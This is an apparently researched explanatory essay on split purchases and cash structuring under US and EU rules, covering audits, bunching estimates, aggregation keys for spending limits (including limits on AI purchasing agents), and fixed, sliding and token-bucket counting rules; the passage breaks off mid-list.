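A government employee who splits an $18,000 camera order to avoid asking for competing quotes has usually broken only a purchasing rule, whereas splitting $18,000 of cash to avoid a bank report is a crime. Unless the split hides theft or a bribe, the employee is more likely to lose a purchase card than to go to prison. The reason for the split matters in both cases (Structuring: splitting cash to avoid a report), but investigators have more evidence in purchasing cases, because an order normally leaves a request, an invoice and a delivery note.

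In a split purchase, a buyer divides one known requirement into smaller purchases to stay under a threshold. Two $9,000 orders from one office are a split purchase only if the buyer knew when placing the first that the office needed both, and divided them because of the threshold.

### The US rule and its rewriting

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Simplified Acquisition Procedures* (2026) bars buyers from splitting a requirement merely to use lighter procedures or to avoid a duty that applies to larger purchases. The ban covers requirements worth more than the micro-purchase threshold ($15,000) or the simplified acquisition threshold (normally $350,000).

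Buyers must generally reserve purchases between the two thresholds for small firms and seek as much competition as is practicable. A cardholder who splits one $24,000 order into two of $12,000 can buy from a favourite supplier without competition. Small firms then miss the chance to bid for a reserved order, and the government may pay a higher price.

The micro-purchase threshold is much lower for work under federal wage laws, at $2,000 for construction and $2,500 for many services. An agency can therefore have a splitting problem if it divides a $6,000 repair into smaller orders, although $6,000 spent on chairs would be an ordinary micro-purchase.

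The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, is replacing all of it. In 2025 it began posting model texts that agencies could adopt immediately, and virtually all have, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The formal proposals for the parts on commercial and simplified purchases came out on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19 and no date for final rules. The older text is still the codified regulation, though most agencies work from the model texts.

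The replacement, FAR Overhaul's *Simplified Procedures for Noncommercial Acquisitions*, keeps the ban on dividing requirements to get below the simplified acquisition threshold. The sentence containing the ban no longer mentions the micro-purchase threshold, and the text refers buyers to another part of the regulation for micro-purchases. This change does not permit cardholders to split purchases, because a micro-purchase is still defined by the aggregate amount of the acquisition.

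### The European rule

Article 5 of Directive 2014/24, the European Union's main law on public contracts, is stricter. The directive requires EU-wide advertising and formal procedures for contracts above certain values. Since January 2026 the threshold has been €216,000, before value added tax, for most supplies and services that local authorities buy. A buyer may not choose a method of estimating a contract's value with the intention of escaping the directive. It also may not split a procurement if doing so has the effect of escaping the directive, unless objective reasons justify the split.

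"Effect" is easier to establish than purpose. Suppose a town buys €300,000 of school furniture through two contracts of €150,000. Under wording like the American "merely to", an auditor has to work out why the town split the purchase. Under the directive, the auditor can start from the fact that neither contract went to EU-wide tender, and the town has to supply a reason. One good reason would be that the contracts came from two units that buy independently, because the directive lets such units estimate the value of their contracts separately.

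Under the directive, a contract's estimated value also includes money the buyer has not yet committed. A one-year cleaning contract at €80,000 with three optional renewals has an estimated value of €320,000, so the buyer can't keep it under the threshold by signing for one year at a time.

Dividing a contract is otherwise lawful under the directive, which encourages buyers to award large contracts in lots so that smaller firms can compete. The buyer must compare the combined value of the lots with the threshold. If a town buys €1 million of school supplies in ten lots of €100,000, the directive covers all ten. Supply and service lots below €80,000 each can be exempt, as long as the exempt lots make up no more than 20% of the total value. This is sensible, because small contracts don't harm competition if the buyer has applied the threshold to their combined value.

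### Repeat orders, later needs and two suppliers

An office that orders $1,800 of toner every month spends $21,600 a year. Each order is well under $15,000, but the office knows in January that it will need toner in December, so a strict reader could call the whole year's supply one requirement. The directive settles this for regular contracts by having the buyer add up similar purchases over 12 months, using either last year's actual spending or next year's expected spending.

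Part 13 of the American regulation sets no such window. The office orders toner monthly because it uses toner monthly, so it probably has not split a purchase, but it has probably missed a bulk discount. The usual remedy is a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement under which staff order from a supplier as needed. Prince George's County in Maryland bans recurring monthly purchases on its purchasing cards, according to the *Purchasing Card Program Performance Audit* (2025) by the county's Office of Audits and Investigations.

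The county's manual also has a useful test for needs that arise later. Items count as one need if they are similar enough to come from a single source and the buyer knew at the first purchase that all of them were necessary. Suppose a clinic buys $9,000 of desks in March and $8,000 more in May. These are two needs if the clinic won a grant in April and hired more nurses, but one need if its director signed the hiring plan in February. The invoices are the same in both cases, so an auditor has to find the hiring plan to tell them apart.

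A test based on what the buyer knew favors offices that don't plan. An office that never plans its purchases knows few of its needs in advance, so fewer of its purchases count as split than at a well-run office that buys the same things. The directive's 12-month window is fairer in this respect because it can be based on actual purchases.

Buying from two suppliers can still split a single requirement. If a city needs 40 identical laptops at $700 each and buys 20 from each of two shops, it has split a $28,000 requirement into two purchases of $14,000. A meeting-room refit with $9,000 of tables from a furniture maker and $8,000 of screens from an electronics shop is harder to classify. Under the county's test these are separate needs, because the items would not normally come from one source, but someone who sees the refit as a single project would disagree. A search that groups purchases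 by supplier misses the laptop split, while one that groups them by project flags the refit (What counts as one transaction). Part 13 does not list "requirement" among its definitions, so agencies have to decide for themselves what counts as one.

### How auditors look for splits

The Prince George's County auditors examined card records for fiscal year 2023, when purchases on more than 250 cards totaled over $12.8 million. The county limits each transaction to $5,000. The auditors searched for purchases by the same person from the same vendor on the same day that together exceeded the limit, and found 123 instances. They tested 13 of these and judged all 13 to be splits.

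If the 13 were a random sample, this result would suggest that at least about 79% of the 123 were splits (at 95% confidence), but the auditors do not explain how they chose them. The county's definition also made splits easy to confirm. Its manual describes a split as a deliberate way around the limit, but also counts requirements divided for other purposes, such as accounting or delivery to separate places, so a purchase divided for an honest reason is still a split. The programme's administrator suggested that some cardholders had been booking travel or training for several people, and agencies mentioned emergencies and the need for speed. Some of the 13 might not have counted as splits under the federal wording, "merely to".

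The county also caps each card's total over a 30-day billing cycle, usually at $25,000. Ten cardholders went over their monthly limits on 15 occasions, by between $28 and $7,924. The administrator said some had received a higher limit that the statement did not yet show, and that the county allows overruns for travel. A cumulative limit with a travel exception would not stop cardholders who split travel bookings.

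The Architect of the Capitol, the agency that maintains the US Capitol and its grounds, requires competition for purchases above $10,000. Its independent office of inspector general (OIG) reviewed the supporting documents for 68 purchases from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that it had chosen by judgment. The OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of the Architect of the Capitol's Compliance* (2024) flagged 28 of them (41%) as potential splits. In one case, a cardholder made two purchases of camera equipment, for $9,870 and $8,574, from one vendor on the same day for a single requester. The inspector general wrote only that the cardholder appeared to have split the requirement.

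Ignorance does not seem to be the main cause. Of 76 cardholders surveyed, 36 replied, and 29 of those found the agency's definition of a split clear. In interviews for a 2019 evaluation, staff had given other reasons: too few purchasing staff, the volume of orders, several people requesting items, and too little storage space. Limited storage is a good reason to buy in small amounts, because an office with little space has to order more often.

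The third audit found the least splitting and had the best evidence. The accounting firm Sikich, working for the inspector general of the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), tested 49 high-risk transactions out of 11,153. The NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) reports that one cardholder with a $5,000 limit paid a merchant $3,209.77 and, a minute later, $2,584.94 for a single truck shipment from two locations in Los Angeles to a presidential library. One purchase request and one joint invoice covered both charges, so the cardholder knew the full cost, even if the two pick-up points might explain the separate charges. A 2019 audit had already recommended that the agency look harder for split purchases, but the agency had not carried out the recommendation by August 2025.

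| Audit | How auditors chose cases | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince George's County Office of Audits and Investigations | Same person, vendor and day, together over $5,000 (123 instances) | 13 instances | 13 splits |
| Architect of the Capitol OIG | Auditors' judgment, from two years of purchases | 68 purchases | 28 potential splits, none confirmed |
| NARA OIG | High-risk transactions, from 11,153 in a year | 49 transactions | One split pair |

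None of these rates applies to purchasing in general. High-risk and judgmental samples overstate how common splits are, and the Prince George's search could only find splits by one person. It would have missed similar purchases on several cards within one department, which the Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General tells managers to look for.

### Why auditors confirm fewer splits than they flag

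Prince George's County is unusual in that it confirmed every case its auditors tested. A computer search uses dates, names and amounts, but the usual definition of a split purchase depends on what the buyer knew and intended. Some flagged purchases will therefore be innocent, and auditors will be unable to prove that others were split. The county's auditors found no invoice or receipt for 5% of the 404 transactions they sampled for other tests. On a separate question at the National Archives, Sikich could not determine who had used a card, partly because the cardholder no longer worked there.

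The confirmed share also depends on the breadth of the search, so a high share may just mean that the auditors looked only for the obvious cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's records contain 1,000 pairs of purchases from the same vendor within a month that together exceed a limit, and that 40 of them are splits. A broad search flags 100 pairs, of which 30 are splits, so auditors with perfect evidence would confirm 30%. A narrow search for same-day pairs flags 20, of which 15 are splits. The confirmed share rises to 75%, but the search misses 25 of the 40 splits.

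When auditors project from a sample, each doubtful case stands for many purchases, so disagreements about doubtful cases can become very large. *DOT Has a $123 Million Purchase-Card Problem. DOT Disputes the Math* (2026), from the news blog Bureaucracy Times, reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general projected that control failures affected $123 million of card purchases, while the department put the figure at $281,000. Both figures cover control failures in general, so neither is an estimate of splitting. The two sides agree that the controls need fixing.

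### Measuring bunching

Auditors judge purchases individually. Economists can estimate how many purchases in a large set have moved below a threshold, without knowing which ones. They estimate what the purchases would have looked like without the threshold, using those far enough from it that it should not have affected them.

1. Sort the purchases into bands of equal width, such as $1,000.
2. Mark out a range around the threshold in which buyers may have changed the amounts, and set those bands aside.
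3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts in the remaining bands.
4. Extend the curve across the range to predict how many purchases each band would have held.
5. Subtract the predicted counts from the observed ones. The surplus below the threshold is the bunching, and there should be a shortfall above it.

In this invented example, the threshold is $15,000 and the excluded range runs from $13,000 to $17,000. Outside that range, the number of purchases falls by four with each $1,000 band, from 100 between $9,000 and $10,000 to 56 between $20,000 and $21,000. A straight line fits these counts exactly, though real data usually need a more flexible curve.

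| Value of purchase | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,000 to $14,000 | 95 | 84 | +11 |
| $14,000 to $15,000 | 141 | 80 | +61 |
| $15,000 to $16,000 | 31 | 76 | −45 |
| $16,000 to $17,000 | 57 | 72 | −15 |

There are 72 more purchases than predicted just below the threshold and 60 fewer just above it. Random variation in a predicted count of 164 is typically about 13 either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain the surplus of 72, though it could easily explain the difference of 12 between the surplus and the shortfall. Researchers often divide the surplus by the predicted count in a band near the threshold, which here gives 72/80, or 0.9.

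The two bands below the threshold contain 236 purchases, and the curve predicts that 164 of them, about 70%, would have been there without the threshold. An auditor who investigated all 236 would therefore be looking mostly at purchases that had nothing to do with it.

The estimate of clustering depends on the excluded range and the shape of the curve, so careful studies try several of each. Sellers also like to charge round prices such as $15,000, whether or not they are thresholds. One solution is to look at purchases near the same amount before it became a threshold. The US increase from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025 can be tested this way. The cluster just below $10,000 should shrink and a new one should form just below $15,000. Clusters may stay where they are at agencies that keep lower limits of their own, such as the National Archives, where most cardholders had a limit of $3,500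 in 2024.

### Honest reasons for bunching

Suppose a school wants $16,000 of laptops but would need quotes for anything over $15,000. It might buy fewer laptops and spend $14,700. The school has avoided the quotes by downsizing, not splitting, because it never buys the remaining laptops. Alternatively, the supplier might cut the price to $14,950 to spare both sides the paperwork, which also saves the school money.

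Estimates lowered to fall below a threshold are more troubling. European thresholds apply to the value an official estimates before bids arrive. An official who thinks a contract will cost between €205,000 and €230,000 can write down €214,000 without clearly lying. If this happens often, final prices should exceed the estimates unusually often for contracts estimated just below the threshold. Researchers can check this when the data include both figures.

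Splitting may not cause bunching. If the school buys the laptops in two orders of $8,000, both are far below $15,000 and the estimator misses the split. If it needs $28,000 of laptops and places two orders of $14,000, two purchases appear just below the threshold and one is missing from far above it. Many versions of the method assume that each purchase missing from just above the threshold reappears once just below it, which suits downsizing and shading but not splitting. To find splits, a researcher has to look, as the auditors did, for a second purchase by the same buyer.

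### Three countries' contracts

Jan Palguta and Filip Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a 2006 Czech reform that created thresholds below which officials could choose which firms to invite to bid, instead of opening the competition to everyone. Contracts began to bunch just below the new thresholds. This manipulation was associated with a threefold increase in the probability that a contract went to an anonymous firm, one whose legal form let its owners stay hidden.

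Because the thresholds were new, the researchers could compare the same amounts before and after they took effect, which deals with the problem that contract values tend to cluster at round numbers anyway. An official who only wanted to save time would have no particular reason to prefer firms with hidden owners, so the finding is hard to explain as innocent shading of contract values. It does not prove corruption, since hidden owners are not necessarily friends of the official.

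In Hungary, a reform let buyers skip open auctions for contracts below a certain anticipated value. Ferenc Szucs, in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), found that anticipated values bunched below the threshold. This makes the effect of the lighter rules hard to measure, because the bunching is partly due to buyers avoiding auctions, and contracts just below the threshold may differ from those just above it in other ways. Szucs used the timing of the reform to separate the effect of discretion from the change in the mix of contracts. He found that discretion raised prices and sent contracts to less productive firms. In his model of buyers' behaviour, much of this is due to favouritism, and the best threshold is well below the actual one.

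Rodrigo Carril's *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion about US federal buying. Carril examined contracts around the simplified acquisition threshold, which was $100,000 until 2010 and then $150,000. He found that American buyers also bunch contracts below the threshold, but estimated that the rules above it prevented only a modest amount of waste compared with the cost of complying with them. He concluded that the best threshold would be higher than the actual one.

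The difference most likely comes from how buyers use their freedom. The rules are mainly a burden if officials mostly use it to get work done faster, but they save money if officials use it to favour friends. Bunching looks the same in both cases, so a government has to look at prices and the winning firms to judge whether its threshold is too high or too low.

Prices alone can also mislead. Carril, Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Michael Walker studied US defence contracts around the $25,000 threshold above which agencies must advertise publicly. Advertising brought in more bidders and lower prices, but the contracts had more delays and cost overruns, especially for complex purchases. A buyer who avoids competition for something complicated may be trying to keep a supplier who does good work. In Italian public works, Decio Coviello, Andrea Guglielmo and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that discretion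 led to the same firms winning repeatedly, but that results were no worse and may have been better.

### Raising the micro-purchase threshold

The House of Representatives has passed a bill to raise the micro-purchase threshold to $25,000 and the simplified acquisition threshold to $500,000. FedScoop's *Bill to modernize federal procurement passes House after stalling last Congress* reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, argued that the thresholds had not changed in a "very long time". The bill has no companion in the Senate, where an earlier version stalled. In July 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, also proposed raising the simplified acquisition threshold to $500,000, according to Greenberg Traurig's *GSA And OMB Propose Legislative Changes To Advance The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

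Inflation is a weak argument for a higher micro-purchase threshold. Congress set the threshold at $2,500 in 1994, and it rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019). Consumer prices slightly more than doubled between 1994 and 2025, so the original threshold equals about $5,400 in 2025 dollars. The current threshold is $15,000, nearly three times that amount. By contrast, the $10,000 cash reporting threshold has lost most of its value since 1972.

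The better argument for a higher threshold is that it would save staff time. Agha and colleagues want a $25,000 threshold for the Defense Department because, in their experience with ships and waterfront units, contracting offices spend too much effort on purchases that a cardholder could make directly. The bill's other sponsor, Eric Burlison, claimed that raising a threshold would save more than $40 million a year and let contracting officers concentrate on larger, riskier purchases. At the $70 per transaction that Agha and colleagues assume, saving $40 million would require moving about 570,000 purchases a year to cards.

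Whether this is a good trade depends on how much competition lowers prices. The $70 saving is 0.35% of a $20,000 purchase. Agha and colleagues also count a 1.3% rebate from the card-issuing bank, worth $260, which brings the saving to $330, or 1.65%. Counting the full rebate is generous, because agencies can already pay for some larger purchases by card and collect it. They count labour savings separately, and including those would raise the figure. But if asking for quotes cuts the price of a typical $20,000 order by 3%, or $600, the government loses money by not asking. The result is uncertain without a good estimate of that percentage for purchases between $15,000 and $25,000. Carril's findings concern much larger contracts and professional contracting officers, so they offer only limited support for giving ordinary cardholders more freedom.

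The audits are also a reason for caution about higher thresholds, which depend on somebody reviewing purchases afterwards, because the reviewers were not doing this well. Prince George's County could not document the monthly reviews that its manual requires. The Architect of the Capitol had told its inspector general that it was using data software to find potential splits, but the follow-up evaluation found that staff still picked purchases by hand from a spreadsheet. Congress had already required stronger controls at executive agencies in 2012, after auditors found employees buying jewellery and game consoles with government cards.

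A higher threshold would make some splits unnecessary. The $18,444 camera order could go through as one purchase under a $25,000 threshold, if the Architect of the Capitol adopted it. But many of the splits that auditors find breach limits that an agency or county set for itself. The National Archives' truck shipment cost $5,794.71, below the general federal threshold of $10,000 at the time, so a higher federal threshold would not have removed the cardholder's reason to split it. A higher threshold would also let buyers who want to avoid competition spend more without it. Two purchases can now total up to $30,000 without rival quotes, and under the House bill they could total $50,000.

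## What counts as one transaction

The federal purchasing rules don't define a "requirement", so each agency has to decide which purchases belong together. Every cumulative limit requires a similar choice of aggregation key, which determines whose transactions, or which kind, count toward the total. For example, a limit of $15,000 per supplier and a limit of $15,000 per employee stop different purchases.

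### One limit, many keys

Suppose a company uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as ordering supplies without a person approving each step. It runs 20 of them as one purchasing team and lets each spend $5,000 a day. Because each agent has its own running total, the team can spend 20 × $5,000 = $100,000 a day without any agent exceeding its limit. If the company instead applies the $5,000 limit to the team's combined spending, the 20 agents can spend at most $5,000 a day between them.

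A cumulative limit of *C* per key lets someone who controls *K* keys move up to *K* × *C* in each window. Moving an amount *A* within one window therefore takes at least *A*/*C* keys, rounded up. The same formula gives the number of payments needed to split *A* under a per-transaction limit of *C*. A per-transaction limit is the extreme case, in which every transaction is its own key and the payer can create as many as they like.

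The bound is useful only if the company knows *K* and can keep it from growing. An employee can't easily become two employees, but a developer might start a twenty-first agent in seconds, which would raise the ceiling to $105,000 with no change to the limit. Whoever sets the limit should therefore choose a key that the people or programs subject to the limit can't create more of, or else control who may create new ones.

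*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that AI agents use to pay each other on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. These systems apply spending limits to an authenticated principal, meaning whoever the system has verified, or to an address that the owner of the money has approved. If an owner approves five addresses for $1,000 each and one agent controls all five, that agent can spend $5,000. Some designs also record which user each agent and session acts for, so a system could add up spending by user.

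### What each key misses

The table compares seven possible keys. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company.

| Key | Splitting it misses | Transactions it wrongly combines |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One person using several accounts | Spouses' separate spending from a joint account |
| Person | Several people acting for one | A club treasurer's own cash and the club's |
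| Beneficial owner | People who act together but own nothing jointly | Independent businesses with the same investor |
| Supplier | One order divided between two shops | Unrelated orders from the same shop |
| Purpose | Parts of one project under different descriptions | Separate needs under one broad label |
| Device | One person with a phone and a laptop | Everyone who uses a library computer |
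| Team | One purchase divided between two teams | Colleagues with unrelated needs |

The keys that are hardest to multiply tend to be the hardest to observe. A bank knows every account number, but a customer can open another account. A buyer who needs 40 laptops still has a single need after splitting the order between two shops, but an auditor has to infer that from the paperwork. Beneficial ownership falls in between, because the bank relies on ownership records that may come from the customer.

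A wider key can also suit some customers but not others. The man in FinCEN's ruling seems to have run his three companies as one business, but another owner might have a bakery and a garage that never share money. If the bakery deposits $6,000 in cash and the garage $5,000 on the same day, totaling deposits by owner produces a report on $11,000, though neither business did anything unusual.

Using several keys at once catches more splitting but can link strangers in a chain. Suppose a bank links any two customers who share an account, a firm or a home. Ana shares an account with her husband Ben, Ben owns a firm with Carl, and Carl lives with Dora. The bank would add Ana's cash to Dora's, although they have never met. Requiring two matches instead of one would break this chain, but the bank would miss people whose only visible connection is a shared address. Systems that monitor AI agents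 are also weak at entity resolution, which is deciding which records belong to the same person or group (AI agents whose small actions add up).

### Linked transactions in EU law

Regulation 2024/1624, the EU's new law against money laundering, defines linked transactions as two or more that have an identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or "other relevant characteristics", over a specific period.

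The definition matters most for customers who deal with a business only occasionally. Banks, money transfer companies and other businesses covered by the law must always identify and check their regular customers, according to the *Consultation on the draft RTS on criteria for identifying business relationships* (2026) from the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). For occasional customers, the checks generally start when one transaction, or several linked ones together, reach a threshold. The threshold is normally €10,000, but the law sets lower ones for riskier business, such as €3,000 for cash and €1,000 for money transfers.

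The regulation left AMLA to work out how a business should recognise a link. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), published for comment in February, uses nearly every key in the table. Businesses would have to consider whether the same person sent or received the money, and whether customers are relatives, business partners or companies with the same parent. They would also consider whether customers are acting together, whether they use the same device or internet address, and whether the payments are for the same purchase, which includes payments in instalments. On October 1, 2026, AMLA announced that it had sent a final draft to the European Commission, which still has to adopt it. The criteria in that draft may differ from February's.

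Meeting one of the February criteria does not by itself make transactions linked, and transactions can be linked without meeting any of them. For most criteria, a business would only have to use information that it has or ought to have. A currency exchange clerk would not have to ask customers about their relatives, but if five people come in together and discuss how much each will change, the clerk has enough information to consider adding up their transactions. This seems fair to small businesses, though the same group could go unnoticed at a busier counter.

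The February draft sets no fixed period for most businesses, which would consider transactions within a "short timeframe" that suits their trade. Currency exchanges, money transfer companies and some crypto firms would use a rolling month. They would also have to treat three transactions within any 12 months as a sign that someone has become a regular customer.

Suppose a man changes €2,500 in cash in January, again in March and again in May. Each amount is below €3,000 and no two fall within a month, so the exchange does not have to add them together. At the third visit, however, it must consider whether he is now a regular customer, whose identity it has to check whatever the amount. Splitting money into more transactions makes him more likely to meet this test, because it depends on the number of visits rather than the amounts.

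### A family's car and a tenant's rent

Article 80 of the same regulation, reproduced in the European Union's *Limits to large cash payments in exchange for goods or services* (2024), bars anyone trading in goods or providing services from accepting or paying more than €10,000 in cash, whether in a single payment or in several that "appear to be linked". The limit takes effect on July 10, 2027, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Countries may set lower limits, and those that already have them keep them.

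Previously, EU law let traders in goods take more than €10,000 in cash if they carried out money laundering checks. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) call that approach ineffective, because traders understood the duties poorly, few authorities supervised them and few reports of suspicious transactions came in. A ban is less demanding for a car dealer, who no longer has to judge whether a customer is suspicious but still has to judge which payments are linked. AMLA's February draft excluded the cash limit from its criteria, so a dealer would have to rely on the regulation itself, perhaps with the criteria as an informal guide.

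Suppose a mother, a father and their adult daughter buy an €18,000 car from a dealer, and each pays €6,000 in cash. Each payment is within the limit, but the three are clearly linked because they come from one family and go to one dealer for one car. The dealer is therefore not allowed to accept all three, and the family would have to pay at least €8,000 some other way.

If the mother instead buys a €9,000 car for herself and the daughter buys another €9,000 car on the same day, the answer is less clear. The family and the dealer are the same, but there are two purchases, and neither woman has split hers. They should probably count as separate transactions, unless the dealer has reason to think that both cars are really for one person.

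The limit does not apply if the family buys from a neighbour. McGuinness (2024), in *Answer given by Ms McGuinness on behalf of the European Commission*, confirmed that one individual may sell a private car to another for €10,000 or more in cash, as long as the sale is not part of either one's business, so a taxi driver buying a cab would not qualify. The family could also deposit the €18,000 at its bank and pay the dealer by transfer. Article 80 exempts bank deposits, but the bank must report deposits above the limit to the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects such reports.

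Monthly rent is a harder case. Suppose a tenant pays a letting company €900 in cash every month. The origin, destination and purpose are identical each time, so whether the payments are linked depends almost entirely on the "specific period", which Article 80 does not set. The total is €900 over one month and €10,800 over a year.

Each payment seems better seen as buying one month's housing. The company was never owed €10,800 at one time, and the tenant pays monthly because rent falls due monthly. If the lease instead required a year's rent in advance and the tenant paid it as two sums of €5,400, those payments would be linked. A court could still see the ordinary lease as a single purchase paid for in instalments, in line with how AMLA's February draft treats instalments. The question will matter more where the limit is lower. Under a €3,000 limit, for instance, the fourth month's rent would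 bring the total to €3,600.

The cash limit has an advantage over rules that depend on banks, because the dealer receives every payment for the car and can add them up from the invoice, even if the family withdrew the cash from three different banks.

### Smurfing

Smurfing is using several people to deposit one person's cash, so that it looks like smaller sums belonging to different people. Waldemar Ratzlaf did something similar when he gave three people cash to buy cashier's cheques for him. A teller serving one of them would have seen an unfamiliar customer making a modest purchase, with nothing to connect it to Ratzlaf's casino debt.

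In principle, the US rule on adding up a customer's cash within one business day (Structuring: splitting cash to avoid a report) already uses the right key. It covers cash "by or on behalf of" the same person, so purchases by Ratzlaf's three helpers would count as his. But a bank can apply the rule only if it knows whom a customer is acting for. It also counts only its own transactions, so in practice the key is one person at one bank. And one person can create several keys by using several names, as the buyer of about 21 cheques did in the leading case before 1986.

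The amounts can grow quickly. Suppose an organiser sends four people to each of five banks on one day, and each key allows $10,000 without a report.

| What the banks know | Key in practice | Most cash with no report |
|---|---|---|
| Each depositor's name, at their own bank | Depositor at one bank (20 keys) | $200,000 |
| Whom the depositors act for, at their own bank | Organiser at one bank (5 keys) | $50,000 |
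| Depositors' names, shared between banks | Depositor at all banks (4 keys) | $40,000 |
| Whom the depositors act for, shared between banks | Organiser at all banks (1 key) | $10,000 |

The organiser commits a crime in every row, but the amount he can move before the daily rule produces a report varies. The banks can bring that amount down to $10,000 only if they know both that the customers are acting for someone else and what those customers did at other banks. An alert teller may discover the first, but cannot learn the second just by being alert.

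### Sharing data between banks

In the United States, some of this adding up happens after the fact, when investigators compare different banks' reports and connect a customer's dealings across them. They can only connect transactions that a bank reported, so they would have missed most of Ratzlaf's cheques.

Pooled reports helped the IRS find people who were splitting cash, but TIGTA found no evidence of crime in about nine tenths of the seizures it could assess. This was largely because of how the IRS chose its cases. Still, TIGTA's audit suggests that better data on who is splitting cash may do little to identify criminals.

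If banks shared information directly, they would be able to notice a pattern earlier. In the EU, Article 75 of the new regulation provides for information-sharing partnerships, which PwC Legal says will become possible from July 2027. PwC Legal advises firms to start preparing the governance, data protection and contracts now, because these take time to set up. The partnerships have no results to judge yet.

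The privacy objection is that finding a few splitters this way means sharing information about many people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose banks pool the records of a million customers, 100 of whom are splitting cash, and the system flags 90 of those 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other customers, or about 5,000 people, then fewer than one in 50 flagged customers is splitting cash. Every bank in the pool might then see those 5,000 people as risky. A customer wrongly suspected by one bank can usually go to another, but he may have nowhere to go if all the banks suspect him.

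Banks could reduce this problem by sharing information only about customers they already have reason to suspect. This might have worked against Ratzlaf, since the banks where he cancelled purchases could have warned the others. It would work less well against an organiser whose depositors never do anything odd at the counter. Pooling all customers' transactions would work better against him, but it also raises the strongest privacy objection. Justifying it would require evidence that it leads to serious criminals, which the structuring seizures do not provide.

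### Who pays for a wide key

Broader keys catch more splitting, but they also combine unrelated people. If twelve fruit pickers walk into a money transfer shop together and each send €90 home, their transfers total €1,080, above the €1,000 threshold. AMLA's February draft gives customers coming in together as an example of acting in concert. Because the money goes to twelve different families, a careful clerk would not link the transfers, but a clerk worried about an inspection might ask all twelve for identification.

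Banks raised similar concerns about the draft. The Luxembourg Bankers' Association (ABBL, 2026) wanted duties to follow meaningful connections between transactions and not "incidental, intermediary-based or purely technical interactions". A shared internet address would often be purely technical. The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) asked for the criteria to serve as indicators of risk and not as automatic triggers. The February draft already partly met this request, because no criterion in it was decisive. But a business that has to take a criterion into account may find it safer to link the transactions than to explain later why it didn't.

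The harm from a wrong grouping depends on what it triggers. The fruit pickers only have to show identification, and a car buyer whom a dealer wrongly links to her mother can still pay by bank transfer. A spending limit does more harm because the people it wrongly combines use up each other's allowance. If each of the company's 20 agents needs $1,000 a day for honest work, a $5,000 team limit blocks three quarters of the $20,000 they need. The first five agents to place their orders use the whole allowance, and the other fifteen get nothing.

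For this reason, wide keys suit controls that lead to a question better than controls that lead to a refusal. A company that needs a firm cap can use two keys, keeping the $5,000 limit per agent and adding a $20,000 limit for the team. All 20 agents could then do their legitimate work, and the most the team could spend in a day would fall from $100,000 to $20,000. However, four faulty agents could still use up the team's limit and leave nothing for the other sixteen.

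## How cumulative and velocity limits count

A daily limit for the purchasing team also needs a rule for when each day begins. If the count resets at midnight, the 20 agents can spend $20,000 at 11:58 p.m. and another $20,000 at 12:02 a.m. The four main counting rules can allow quite different totals under the same limit.

The examples here use a limit of $1,000 a day on one account and assume that requests arrive one at a time. Simultaneous requests cause a separate problem, covered in "Keeping the running total correct".

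### Four counting rules

A fixed window is a set period, such as a calendar day, whose total resets to zero when the next period begins.

1. At midnight, set the total to zero.
2. When a request arrives, add its amount to the total.
3. If the result is $1,000 or less, approve the request and keep the new total. Otherwise refuse it.

If a $1,000 daily limit resets at midnight, someone can spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after, or $2,000 within minutes. They can't spend more than $2,000 in any 24-hour period, because it overlaps with at most two calendar days.

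The payment company Stripe uses fixed windows for the cards that businesses issue through it. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, new cards have a default limit of $500 a day, and each day starts at midnight UTC. That is early evening in New York, so a thief could spend $500 just before the reset and another $500 just after it, while the shops are still open.

A sliding window covers the 24 hours before each request, whenever the request arrives.

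1. Add up the payments approved in the past 24 hours, ignoring any that are exactly 24 hours old.
2. Add the amount of the new request.
3. If the result is $1,000 or less, approve the request. Otherwise refuse it.

A $1,000 limit with a sliding 24-hour window allows no more than $1,000 in any 24-hour period. When the system approves the last payment in a period, it counts every earlier payment in that period, so the total cannot exceed the limit. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a limit of this kind for cryptocurrency wallets that AI agents operate. A transaction that would exceed the limit needs the owner's approval through two-factor authentication. The drawback of a sliding window is that the system has to keep the time and amount of every recent payment.

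A token bucket is an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. In this example, the maximum is $1,000 and the refill rate is $1,000 a day.

1. When a request arrives, add the refill since the last request to the balance, but stop at $1,000.
2. If the request is no larger than the balance, approve it and subtract its amount.
3. Otherwise refuse it.

Spending over any period equals the allowance at the start, plus refills, minus the allowance left at the end. The starting allowance is at most the maximum *b*, and refills over a time *T* at rate *r* are at most *rT*, so spending is at most *b* + *rT*. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), in *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, apply the same bound to internet traffic. With a maximum of $1,000 and a refill rate of $1,000 a day, the bound is $2,000 in 24 hours. A thief would reach it by spending the full allowance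 at noon and the refill by noon the next day. This is slower than the rush at midnight, because the allowance refills by only about 69 cents a minute.

Token buckets are popular with services that move digital money between blockchains, perhaps because they need little storage. Chainlink's *How Rate Limits Work* lists the remaining balance and the time of the last refill as the only changing figures its limiter tracks. However, a bucket can let through more in a day than its stated limit suggests. Hyperlane's *Rate Limited ISM* describes a bucket that starts full and refills over one day, and its example labels a maximum of $1 million as "per day". An attacker who went unnoticed for 24 hours could take almost $2 million.

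The last rule is a running total with no time reset.

1. When a request arrives, add its amount to everything the account has ever spent.
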